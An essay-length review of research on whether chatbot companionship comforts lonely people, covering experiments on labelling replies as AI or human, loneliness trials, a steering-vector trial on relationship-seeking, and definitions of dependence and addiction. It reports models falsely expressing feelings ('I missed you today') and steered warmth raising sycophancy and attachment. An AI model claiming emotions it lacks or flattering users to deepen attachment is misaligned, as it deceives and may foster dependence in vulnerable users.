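The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 to robot pets such as Sony's AIBO dog. He argued that owners can benefit greatly from a robot pet only if they systematically delude themselves about what it is. In his view, indulging in such sentimentality breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and companies that design robots to encourage the delusion also act wrongly. By the same reasoning, the widower's calm would come from self-deception, and the developer would be at fault for encouraging it.

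Some critics likewise call the empathy in language models' replies fake and deceptive, as Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) point out in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Others think it matters more whether the recipient feels cared for.

Sparrow's first premise doesn't seem to hold for many users. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, a 47-year-old man said, "It felt good, even though I wasn't talking to a human." He felt cared for and listened to. A 20-year-old who had lost his father said that ChatGPT answered like someone who genuinely cared, although he sensed no real person behind the messages. He opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden, so the absence of a person seems to have been part of what helped him.

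*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots a theory of intimacy which holds that people feel close to someone whose replies make them feel understood, validated and cared for. A model can write such replies, and a user can respond to them without forming any opinion about the model.

In the guest essay *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that a person can correctly judge that a model doesn't care and still regularly experience the relationship as one of mutual care. Helton adds that people attribute human traits to things so readily that the habit may affect perception itself.

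An experience that conflicts with a belief isn't always a deception. Someone who jumps at a coat on a door may know that it is a coat. Similarly, a user with accurate beliefs about a model seems to satisfy Sparrow's duty. Sparrow's defenders could reply that an accurate belief matters little if it never affects what the user does. Suppose a man says that the model can't be lonely but stays up late to keep it company. The false impression is guiding his behaviour, despite what he says. This reply doesn't apply to the widower, because he does nothing for the model's sake.

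It may apply to others, such as any companion users in the Elon survey who meant it literally when they agreed that AI cares about their well-being. A model's personality can make that belief more or less likely. If the model has no feelings, "I missed you today" is false, whereas "That sounds like a hard day" is not about the model. A developer can avoid telling users this falsehood by training the model not to say things like the first sentence.

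Even when comfort comes from deception, it can be judged separately from the deception. If a doctor passes off sugar pills as painkillers and the patient hurts less, the relief is real even though the doctor lied. A developer could likewise count a deceived user's relief as a benefit and still refuse to provide it by lying. This reasoning works less well for a user who is happy because he thinks the model loves him. He is happy about something that isn't true, and he would probably feel humiliated if he found out.

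### The same words under two labels

Psychologists can test how much comfort depends on believing a person is there. They show people the same reply, tell some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare how the two groups rate it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a reply and who participants thought had written it. Participants who described a difficult situation of their own felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from people without training, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Wakslak told USC (2024) that the two effects essentially cancelled each other out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by the AI and the humans when replies were labelled accurately.

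Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the label (human or AI) changed. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and received a reply a minute later. Those who thought another participant had written it rated it as more empathic than those who thought an AI had, with an effect size of 0.34 standard deviations. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one with the human label would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

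Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect. Other researchers have looked for the same penalty in different settings. Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelled medical advice as coming from a human, an AI or both. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from real students or from students an AI had invented, and the label was true for some participants and false for others. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked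 people to judge advice on someone else's troubled relationship.

| Experiment | People compared | What they rated | Drop under an AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 700 | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
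| Kleinert and colleagues, second study | 334 | Closeness to a conversation partner | About 0.25 |
| Festor and colleagues, first study | 486 | Quality of relationship advice to someone else | About 0.1 for human texts and 0.2 for AI texts; not significant |

The figures in the last two rows are converted from the published averages to the same scale as the others. Most of the effects are small by the usual conventions. The label may matter less to onlookers than to people who receive a reply. Festor and colleagues found no clear penalty, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues' outside raters judged AI replies more compassionate even when they knew the source. But the differences between the studies are too small to be sure. Some people also pay little attention to labels. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of their 931 initial participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions.

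### What people discount when they know

One explanation for the penalty is that people discount specifically what they think a machine can't do, and the results partly support this. Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly reduced how much people thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them, but its effect on how well they felt understood was smaller and not statistically significant.

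General distrust of AI probably also explains some of the penalty. Reis and colleagues found that the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of medical advice by 0.28 standard deviations, although advice can be reliable without coming from someone who cares. In Yin and colleagues' study, people with a more positive view of AI penalised it less. Kleinert and colleagues' participants wrote answers about 8% shorter when they thought their partner was an AI, so they may have felt less close partly because they wrote less.

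Replies keep much of their effect when people know that an AI wrote them. In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, closeness rose over the exchange by 1.21 points among people who thought their partner was human and by 1.03 points among those who thought it was an AI. In Zhao's replication, people rated the reply's empathy at about 8.5 out of 10 when told it came from an AI and 9.2 when told it came from a human. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, also found that reactions depended on how good and human-like the responses seemed.

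People who know in advance whether a response comes from a human or an AI often avoid the AI, but like its responses when they do choose it. In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, each with 148 to 196 people, participants chose a human response 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI responses they had chosen higher than the human ones, either for quality or for making them feel heard. The difference was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies. It was only 0.21 in a separate study that used carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders, and 0.26 when people described situations from their own lives.

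However, participants rated AI responses only when they had picked AI, so the ratings may partly reflect getting what they wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) supports this explanation. The human responses were also short notes from strangers, so none of these results suggests that the widower would rather hear from a model than from an old friend.

Developers can use these experiments to respond to the charge of deception. A developer can honestly provide only the comfort that remains when users know they are talking to an AI, because that comfort doesn't depend on a false belief. A developer estimating emotional benefit should therefore rely on people who know what they are talking to, and leave out any extra comfort that comes from thinking a person is there. Most of these ratings followed a single reply or a short exchange, so they are weak evidence about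 someone who has talked to the same Replika character for a year.

The experiments can't settle whether being cared for is valuable in itself. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) distinguishes people's judgement of a response from their judgement of its source, and observes that neither determines what the AI is doing. Some of Kleinert and colleagues' participants thought their answers came from an AI when they in fact came from real students, and the participants' belief didn't change that. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* makes the similar point that a parent's genuine empathy keeps its value even when the child doubts it. If care can be valuable without being noticed, then its absence can be a loss that nobody notices. The widower might feel completely heard and still be missing something that no survey of his feelings would detect.

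### Whether the habit wears down the capacity for friendship

Critics can accept that comfort from a model has some value and still argue that getting it damages something more important. Helton makes a version of this argument about "pseudo-friendships", in which a person becomes emotionally attached to a model and tries to exercise the capacity for friendship on it. Helton argues that the attempt must fail because a model can neither care nor receive care for its own sake. Helton regards friendship as a central human capacity, like the capacity for knowledge, and thinks blocking its exercise is bad in itself.

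Despite the essay's title, Helton's argument doesn't depend on users getting worse at friendship with people, though Helton says this may also happen. Similarly, a man who blocks someone's path on the pavement interferes with their freedom of movement even if they can walk just as well afterwards. Helton accepts that the relief of loneliness may outweigh the harm, and excludes from the argument people who use a model for other purposes, such as practising conversation or relieving boredom.

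A reader commenting under the essay makes a good objection. Blocking someone's path is wrong because it frustrates their aim. A person who ties their own legs together for a joke blocks the same capacity but does nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a user who knowingly talks to a model as if it were a friend, and gets the relief they wanted, hasn't had their aim frustrated.

Helton's definition makes this objection harder to answer. A pseudo-friend must be attempting friendship, but Helton allows that some pseudo-friends know the care isn't mutual. It is hard to see how someone can attempt what they are sure is impossible. They can enjoy the model's company without attempting friendship. Helton's argument is strongest for users who believe the model may love them back, and much weaker for those who only feel as if it does.

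The commenter thought that an account of skills wasting away would work better, and Lott and Hasselberger suggest one. Close friendships require patience, honesty, forgiveness and sacrifice, and people develop these virtues by practising them. A model requires nothing of its users, and some say that this is what they like about it. Lott and Hasselberger fear that people who get used to such a companion will come to see relationships as existing for their own benefit. Tiberius similarly worries that a flattering chatbot that never causes trouble and can be switched off at any time doesn't prepare young people for friendship with other people.

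Companion use would harm friendships this way only if being a friend takes practice, and if companion use replaces that practice or teaches bad habits. The first condition is plausible, and the second depends on the user. If a person would otherwise have spent an hour alone, spending it with a model is no worse for their friendships. Tiberius also says that chatbots help some people become better at talking with their human friends. Lott and Hasselberger offer reasons to worry, but no measurements of people's friendships before and after companion use.

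*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that receiving AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. People who come to prefer a different source of support may practise less with the old one, but the change in preference doesn't mean they have lost the ability to use it.

The widower was married for decades and probably won't forget how to be a friend. The fifteen-year-old who has stopped seeing friends has more to lose, because he is still learning how to apologise and how to sit through someone else's bad mood. How much he loses also depends on the model's personality. If the model always takes his side when he describes a quarrel, he learns nothing about the other boy, but if it asks how the quarrel looked to him, he at least practises something friends have to do.

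## How much benefit users get and how long it lasts

How much weight developers should give comfort depends partly on how much users get and how long it lasts. People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but most trials that run for weeks find little or no lasting improvement. Surveys conducted over a year link companion use to slightly lower well-being, but they can't show that the chatbots cause it.

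This pattern is partly because researchers measure two kinds of loneliness. Momentary loneliness is how lonely someone feels right now. General loneliness is how often they feel left out or short of company overall. The widower could feel much less alone at ten in the evening and still report a week later that he has nobody to talk to.

### After fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI but were told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

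| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. But each of those groups had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them. The strangers were other paid participants, and some may have been poor company. The second row is the least reliable because it includes only the 37% of that group who believed the story.

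In a later version of the research, the companion also reduced loneliness more than journaling did, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's report of a seminar by De Freitas.

Another of the experiments directly tested the effect of the model's personality. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people the same model, GPT-4, with one of three sets of instructions. "Jessie" was caring and friendly, a general assistant was formal and offered no emotional responses, and a third chatbot would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the formal assistant, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. People also felt more heard by Jessie (71 points out of 100) than by the formal assistant (25 points).

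Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, this is good evidence that a warm manner causes relief and that having something to type to is not enough. But the effect is probably larger than what users would lose if a developer made an ordinary assistant slightly less warm. The formal assistant was so stiff that few companies would release it. It avoided all personal interaction and showed a message asking people to wait while it processed their request.

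Asking people about loneliness just before a friendly chat might also prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. To check this, the researchers asked 713 new participants about loneliness only at the end. Those who talked to Jessie had a loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who talked to the grammar and arithmetic chatbot.

### After a week or two

To see whether the relief continued, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven sessions, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session, or 0.2 standard deviations. After chatting, they were less lonely than the 362 people in the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

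The relief came back every day but didn't build up. The measurements suggest that most of each day's improvement had gone by the next session, though nobody checked exactly when it faded. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in the companion group, but it also fell in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of research on companion apps, describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

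Temporary relief from loneliness is still a benefit, but a developer shouldn't describe a product that provides only temporary relief as a treatment, because it eases the feeling without fixing the cause.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether daily conversations reduce general loneliness. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. They had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

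404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam. Writing one sentence a day in a journal reduced loneliness as much as texting Sam did. Yet students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. This trial and the one-week trial are therefore compatible, because a chatbot can improve someone's mood over the next hour more than a journal does without making them any less lonely in general than a journal would.

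Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. Lott and Hasselberger made a similar point about friendship. The trial provides some evidence for it, but didn't vary how much support students could give.

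The human partners also had practical advantages, such as being able to suggest meeting for lunch. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they texted, and that a third of the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

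A university could act on this result by pairing up students, but a developer usually can't offer the widower a person to text, so the comparison with the journal is more relevant to its choice. In that comparison, a supportive chatbot improved mood but had no additional effect on loneliness.

A longer, six-week trial described by De Freitas had more favourable results. Students assigned a companion built to improve well-being became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students who weren't assigned it. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit may have come from having any daily routine. The journal in Li and colleagues' trial helped to rule out that explanation for its own results.

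### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked).

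Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but so did time with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether either change would have happened without it, for example because of holidays or the season.

The expressive voice was the closest this trial came to varying the chatbot's personality. In the March 2025 preprint, people who used it ended slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But that analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which the voice affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference or hide one. In another version of the abstract, on the MIT Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

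In both versions, people who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so this is only a correlation and doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. The short chat times also make that explanation doubtful. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Someone who chats for ten minutes instead of five loses only five minutes, which is hardly enough to end a friendship. It seems more likely that people who were becoming lonelier chatted more, although the trial can't confirm this either.

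### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials most relevant to a developer's decision. The researchers varied how strongly one model, Llama 3.1 70B, sought a personal bond while keeping most of its other abilities much the same.

They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. All the later layers then work from the altered numbers, and the model's replies change:

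new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it more formal and distant.

To find the right vector, the researchers used other language models to help write thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One reply was relationship-seeking, with features such as humour, simulated emotion or claims of lived experience, and the other avoided these. A training program then randomly added or subtracted the vector at each step. When it added the vector, it adjusted the vector's numbers to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely. When it subtracted the vector, it did the opposite, so the finished vector can make a model either more or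 less relationship-seeking.

A developer would normally change a model's tone with written instructions, but users can persuade a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked models with such instructions to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The scores of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This stability mattered for the experiment because participants who could change their model's personality would have changed the treatment they received.

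The main trial ran for four weeks in spring 2025 with 2,026 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each person was randomly assigned one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of topic (personal and emotional, or British politics) and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and took a follow-up survey about a month later.

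### What each dose did

People's liking for the model, their attachment to it, their tendency to see it as a friend and their wish for AI companionship in future all peaked at 0.5, the moderately warm setting. At 1, the warmest, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that open displays of emotion from a machine put people off. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose each year. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.27, between the unsteered model and the 0.5 setting.

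Most of the results compare the two warm settings, taken together, with the two cold ones. The first seven differences below are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +5.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How much they liked it | +7.4 | Advantage shrank |
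| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (not significant) | Steady |
| Mood after a chat | +2.9 | Fell with warm models |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm models |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked before and after |
| Emotional health | −0.02 (not significant) | Asked before and after |
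| Social health | +0.05 (not significant) | Asked before and after |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, while social health combines loneliness and contact with other people. Within the narrow margins of error, warmth could have made emotional health anywhere from 0.10 standard deviations worse to 0.06 better, and social health from 0.04 worse to 0.13 better. So compared with a month with a cold model, a month with a warm one did not noticeably improve or harm the average participant's emotional or social health.

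Warmth therefore made each conversation slightly more pleasant, though this effect shrank with repetition. It also made people more attached without improving their lives overall. A developer that counts emotional benefit should include the small improvements in mood, but this trial gives no basis for including a lasting benefit.

Warm models had their largest advantage in the first conversation, and participants gradually came to like the cold models more. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. If they rely on ratings from first sessions, they will overestimate how much their regular users value warmth.

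At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. About 44% did, compared with 28% of people who had used the model only once. People said goodbye to the coldest version of the model surprisingly often, perhaps out of curiosity, and 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

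Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the model less as the weeks passed but were sadder each time the chats ended, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. Overall, 23% of participants showed it. About one more person showed it for every 20 given a warm model instead of a cold one. When the researchers compared warm models used for emotional topics with cold models used for politics, it was one more for every 12.

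The pattern falls well short of dependence, because participants could fit it without any damage to their lives. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and some sadness at the end of a pleasant routine is normal. But participants were assigned to the warm model at random, so its personality caused the extra cases.

People assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. This difference is very small. In a random pairing, the person who had discussed emotions would be worse off about 53% of the time. Emotional conversations may lead people to dwell on their problems, or political ones may do people some good. The second explanation fits the single-session study better. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics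 for a month improved by 0.16 standard deviations, while those who discussed their feelings were no different. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Memory had little effect. Most participants noticed when the model remembered them, but memory didn't make them like the model more or improve their well-being. It raised how much they saw the model as a friend by 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 for relationship-seeking. A model's manner may matter more than its memory of past chats in making users feel its presence.

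The steering vector also changed more than warmth. Across a wider range of doses than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants with a warmer model probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial can't show how much of their attachment came from being agreed with. The trial also didn't include anyone like the widower on his worst evening, choosing for himself when to talk and what about. Participants were paid to chat on a schedule with a model much weaker than current ones. A lonely person who turns to a chatbot when they need it could benefit more than the average participant did.

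### A year of companion use

Nobody has assigned people to use a companion for a year, so the longest studies follow people who chose for themselves whether to use one. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% of respondents in each survey had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

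Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who used chatbots more at that point tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. This could be a vicious circle, but the evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation rests on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

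The order of events also can't establish the cause. Someone who is slowly falling out with their friends might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, but would have felt that way even without it. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, which helps, but a survey can't list every reason people grow lonely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. At the second survey, people who scored higher on any of these measures spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, the loss of human contact because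 time or effort goes to an AI instead.

The links are weak. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. That gap corresponded to a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for an individual to notice. Once the researchers accounted for time with others, chatbot use had no significant remaining link to well-being.

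The study also measured chatbot use, human contact and later well-being all in the second survey. Causation could therefore run the other way, with people using Character.AI more because they had lost company. Well over half of the original users did not complete the second survey, and those who did may differ from the rest.

An earlier study of what people confide in AI companions, from the same Stanford laboratory, was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It found lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers asked about conversation time, readiness to share sensitive information,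 close human relationships and six aspects of well-being, then calculated the correlations between them. These correlations can't show whether the chatbots lowered users' well-being or whether people who were already struggling turned to them for support. People with few friends and serious troubles have more to confide and fewer people to confide in, so they would probably report both heavy disclosure and low well-being even if the chatbot helped them.

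A two-year study led by Aalto University similarly found that companions comforted users in the short term but could draw them away from human relationships (HIIT, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*).

### Why short experiments and long surveys disagree

Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a chat, while the year-long surveys covered months of ordinary life. A chatbot could make people feel better every evening they use it without changing how they feel in an average month, because they spend most of the month doing other things.

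Novelty explains some of the rest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found a warm model much more engaging than a cold one in the first session, but less than half of that advantage remained by the twentieth. A 15-minute experiment measures only the start of that decline, when the advantage is largest.

Selection probably matters more. The year-long surveys compare people who chose to use chatbots more with people who chose to use them less, and Folk and Dunn directly observed that lonely people choose them more. Heavier users could therefore be lonelier even if chatbots didn't cause their loneliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who began with worse social health found the conversations less engaging but ended with a stronger wish for AI companionship. A survey can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but it can't fully adjust for whether their lives were already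 getting better or worse.

Displacement is the explanation that would worry a developer most, but the trials were poorly designed to detect it because their participants typically chatted for five to ten minutes a day. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who talk to AI for social purposes and found that they averaged about five and a half hours a week, or 47 minutes a day. That is enough time to replace a phone call or an evening out. Trials with brief sessions could therefore find no harm even if heavy use is harmful.

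However, time with a chatbot may replace television rather than time with friends. It may even lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it than people who used the AI for something unrelated. The same article reports that Americans and others in 22 studies spoke fewer words aloud each year between 2005 and 2019, before current chatbots existed. A fall in human contact among chatbot users may therefore partly continue an older trend.

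The best-supported causal claims are about short periods and modest use. Warm chatbots relieve momentary loneliness. Over two weeks, texting with a person reduces general loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot does. Over a month, a relationship-seeking personality increases attachment without improving well-being. It is plausible but unproven that companion use makes people lonelier over a year. To test this, researchers could randomly offer some regular users a less relationship-seeking version of the same companion and follow everyone for a year, including those who leave.

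### Differences between users

An average effect near zero can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The survey had no comparison group, and people can't know for certain what they would have done without the app. But if even a fraction of those users are right, the benefit to them is very large, and a small trial of average adults would be unlikely to detect it.

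Researchers disagree about whether lonelier people gain more. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the loneliest participants got the most immediate relief, according to Sasin. Some of this could be a statistical effect, since high loneliness scores have more room to drop and tend to move closer to average on the next test anyway. The Stanford study found lower well-being among people with few human ties who turned to AI for support. Both results could be true of the same person if AI companionship brings short-term relief without making them less isolated over time.

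Sahandi and Banks's survey fits that possibility. They sorted users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Users with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the relationship, but general loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. A single survey can't show what the bond caused.

Kirk and colleagues found larger differences between people with different habits and attitudes. Participants who already used AI heavily were more attached to their model than those who had rarely or never used AI, scoring 11 points higher on sadness at parting and 20 points higher on wanting future companionship. People who had liked the idea of a warm AI before the trial also became more attached, as did religious participants on several measures.

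The trial doesn't support making models cooler for these groups in particular. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether some kinds of people reacted more strongly than others to the combination of a warm model and emotional topics. None was significant after correction for the number of tests, though tests of this kind need very large samples and could have missed a real difference. The heavy users were more attached to AI in general, including the cold versions.

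The trials largely leave out the people developers worry about most. According to Dunn, it is unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and most students in the two-week trial were not lonely. The trials recruited adults and university students, so they don't directly measure how a month with a warm model would affect a fifteen-year-old who has stopped seeing friends.

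## Dependence and what users would endorse on reflection

A severely lonely person may get more comfort from a model than the average trial participant did, and may also find it harder to do without. Critics tend to call this dependence addiction, though those who feel it often describe it as love. A developer that can't distinguish addiction from love will either overlook harm or treat ordinary affection as an illness.

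### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

Reliance is regular use of something to meet a need, and it can be good or bad for the user. Someone who needs glasses to read, for example, relies on them every day and has no reason to use them less.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular person or thing that a similar one can't easily replace. An identical pair of glasses can replace a broken pair, but another person with the same sense of humour can't replace a close friend who has died.

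Dependence here means reliance that a user finds hard to give up and that damages other parts of their life. Many people feel ill if they suddenly stop taking an antidepressant, and doctors sometimes call this bodily adaptation alone dependence. But a patient whose tablets let her sleep and go to work isn't dependent in the sense used here, because they improve the rest of her life.

Addiction is dependence with compulsion. An addicted gambler craves the slot machine and goes back to it after deciding to stop, even as his losses mount. People can also be dependent without craving. A man who lets a model settle every disagreement with his wife might lose confidence in his own judgement without ever craving a chat.

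| | Reliance | Attachment | Dependence | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading glasses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Close friend | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Antidepressant that works | Yes | No | No, even if stopping is unpleasant | No |
| Slot machine, for a compulsive gambler | Yes, often as an escape | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

Studies of AI use often mix up attachment, addiction and practical dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds a similar problem in questionnaires about AI dependence. Some written specifically for chatbots cover symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal. These may not distinguish emotional from practical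 dependence, so a programmer who can't work without a model could score as high as someone who can't sleep without talking to one. Others measure strong attachment but no signs of dependence.

Some users describe dependence in the full sense. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, surveyed 344 Character.AI users through two Reddit forums, one for people trying to quit. "I deleted the app three times... I keep reinstalling it," one wrote. Another still craved the app after almost half a year in a rehabilitation centre. Bhat found accounts of compulsive use in 77% of the responses, but a survey that recruits from a recovery forum can't show how common such use is. The same limit applies to Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive chatbot use. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) links the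 addictive use they studied to how quickly and easily chatbots grant almost any request.

### Wanting something without liking it

Heavy use doesn't prove that people value a companion, because people can want something without liking it. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. Kirk and colleagues explain that the two normally go together but can separate, so that people pursue something more while enjoying it less. A compulsive gambler, for example, may get no pleasure from the last hour at the machine and still be unable to leave.

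In the four-week trial, liking and wanting the model usually changed in the same direction, with both rising for 45% of participants and both falling for 19%. Another 13% came to like the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad to lose something they feel no urge to use. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment grows. But they argue that their participants differed from happy couples because the participants' sense of being understood also fell, by 1.7 points out of 100 each week.

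A developer can't tell from hours of use whether a companion is good for its user. Someone can spend more time at a slot machine than with a friend and benefit less. Heavy use doesn't prove harm either, since people wear glasses all day. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be using a companion for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a central part of managing their emotions.

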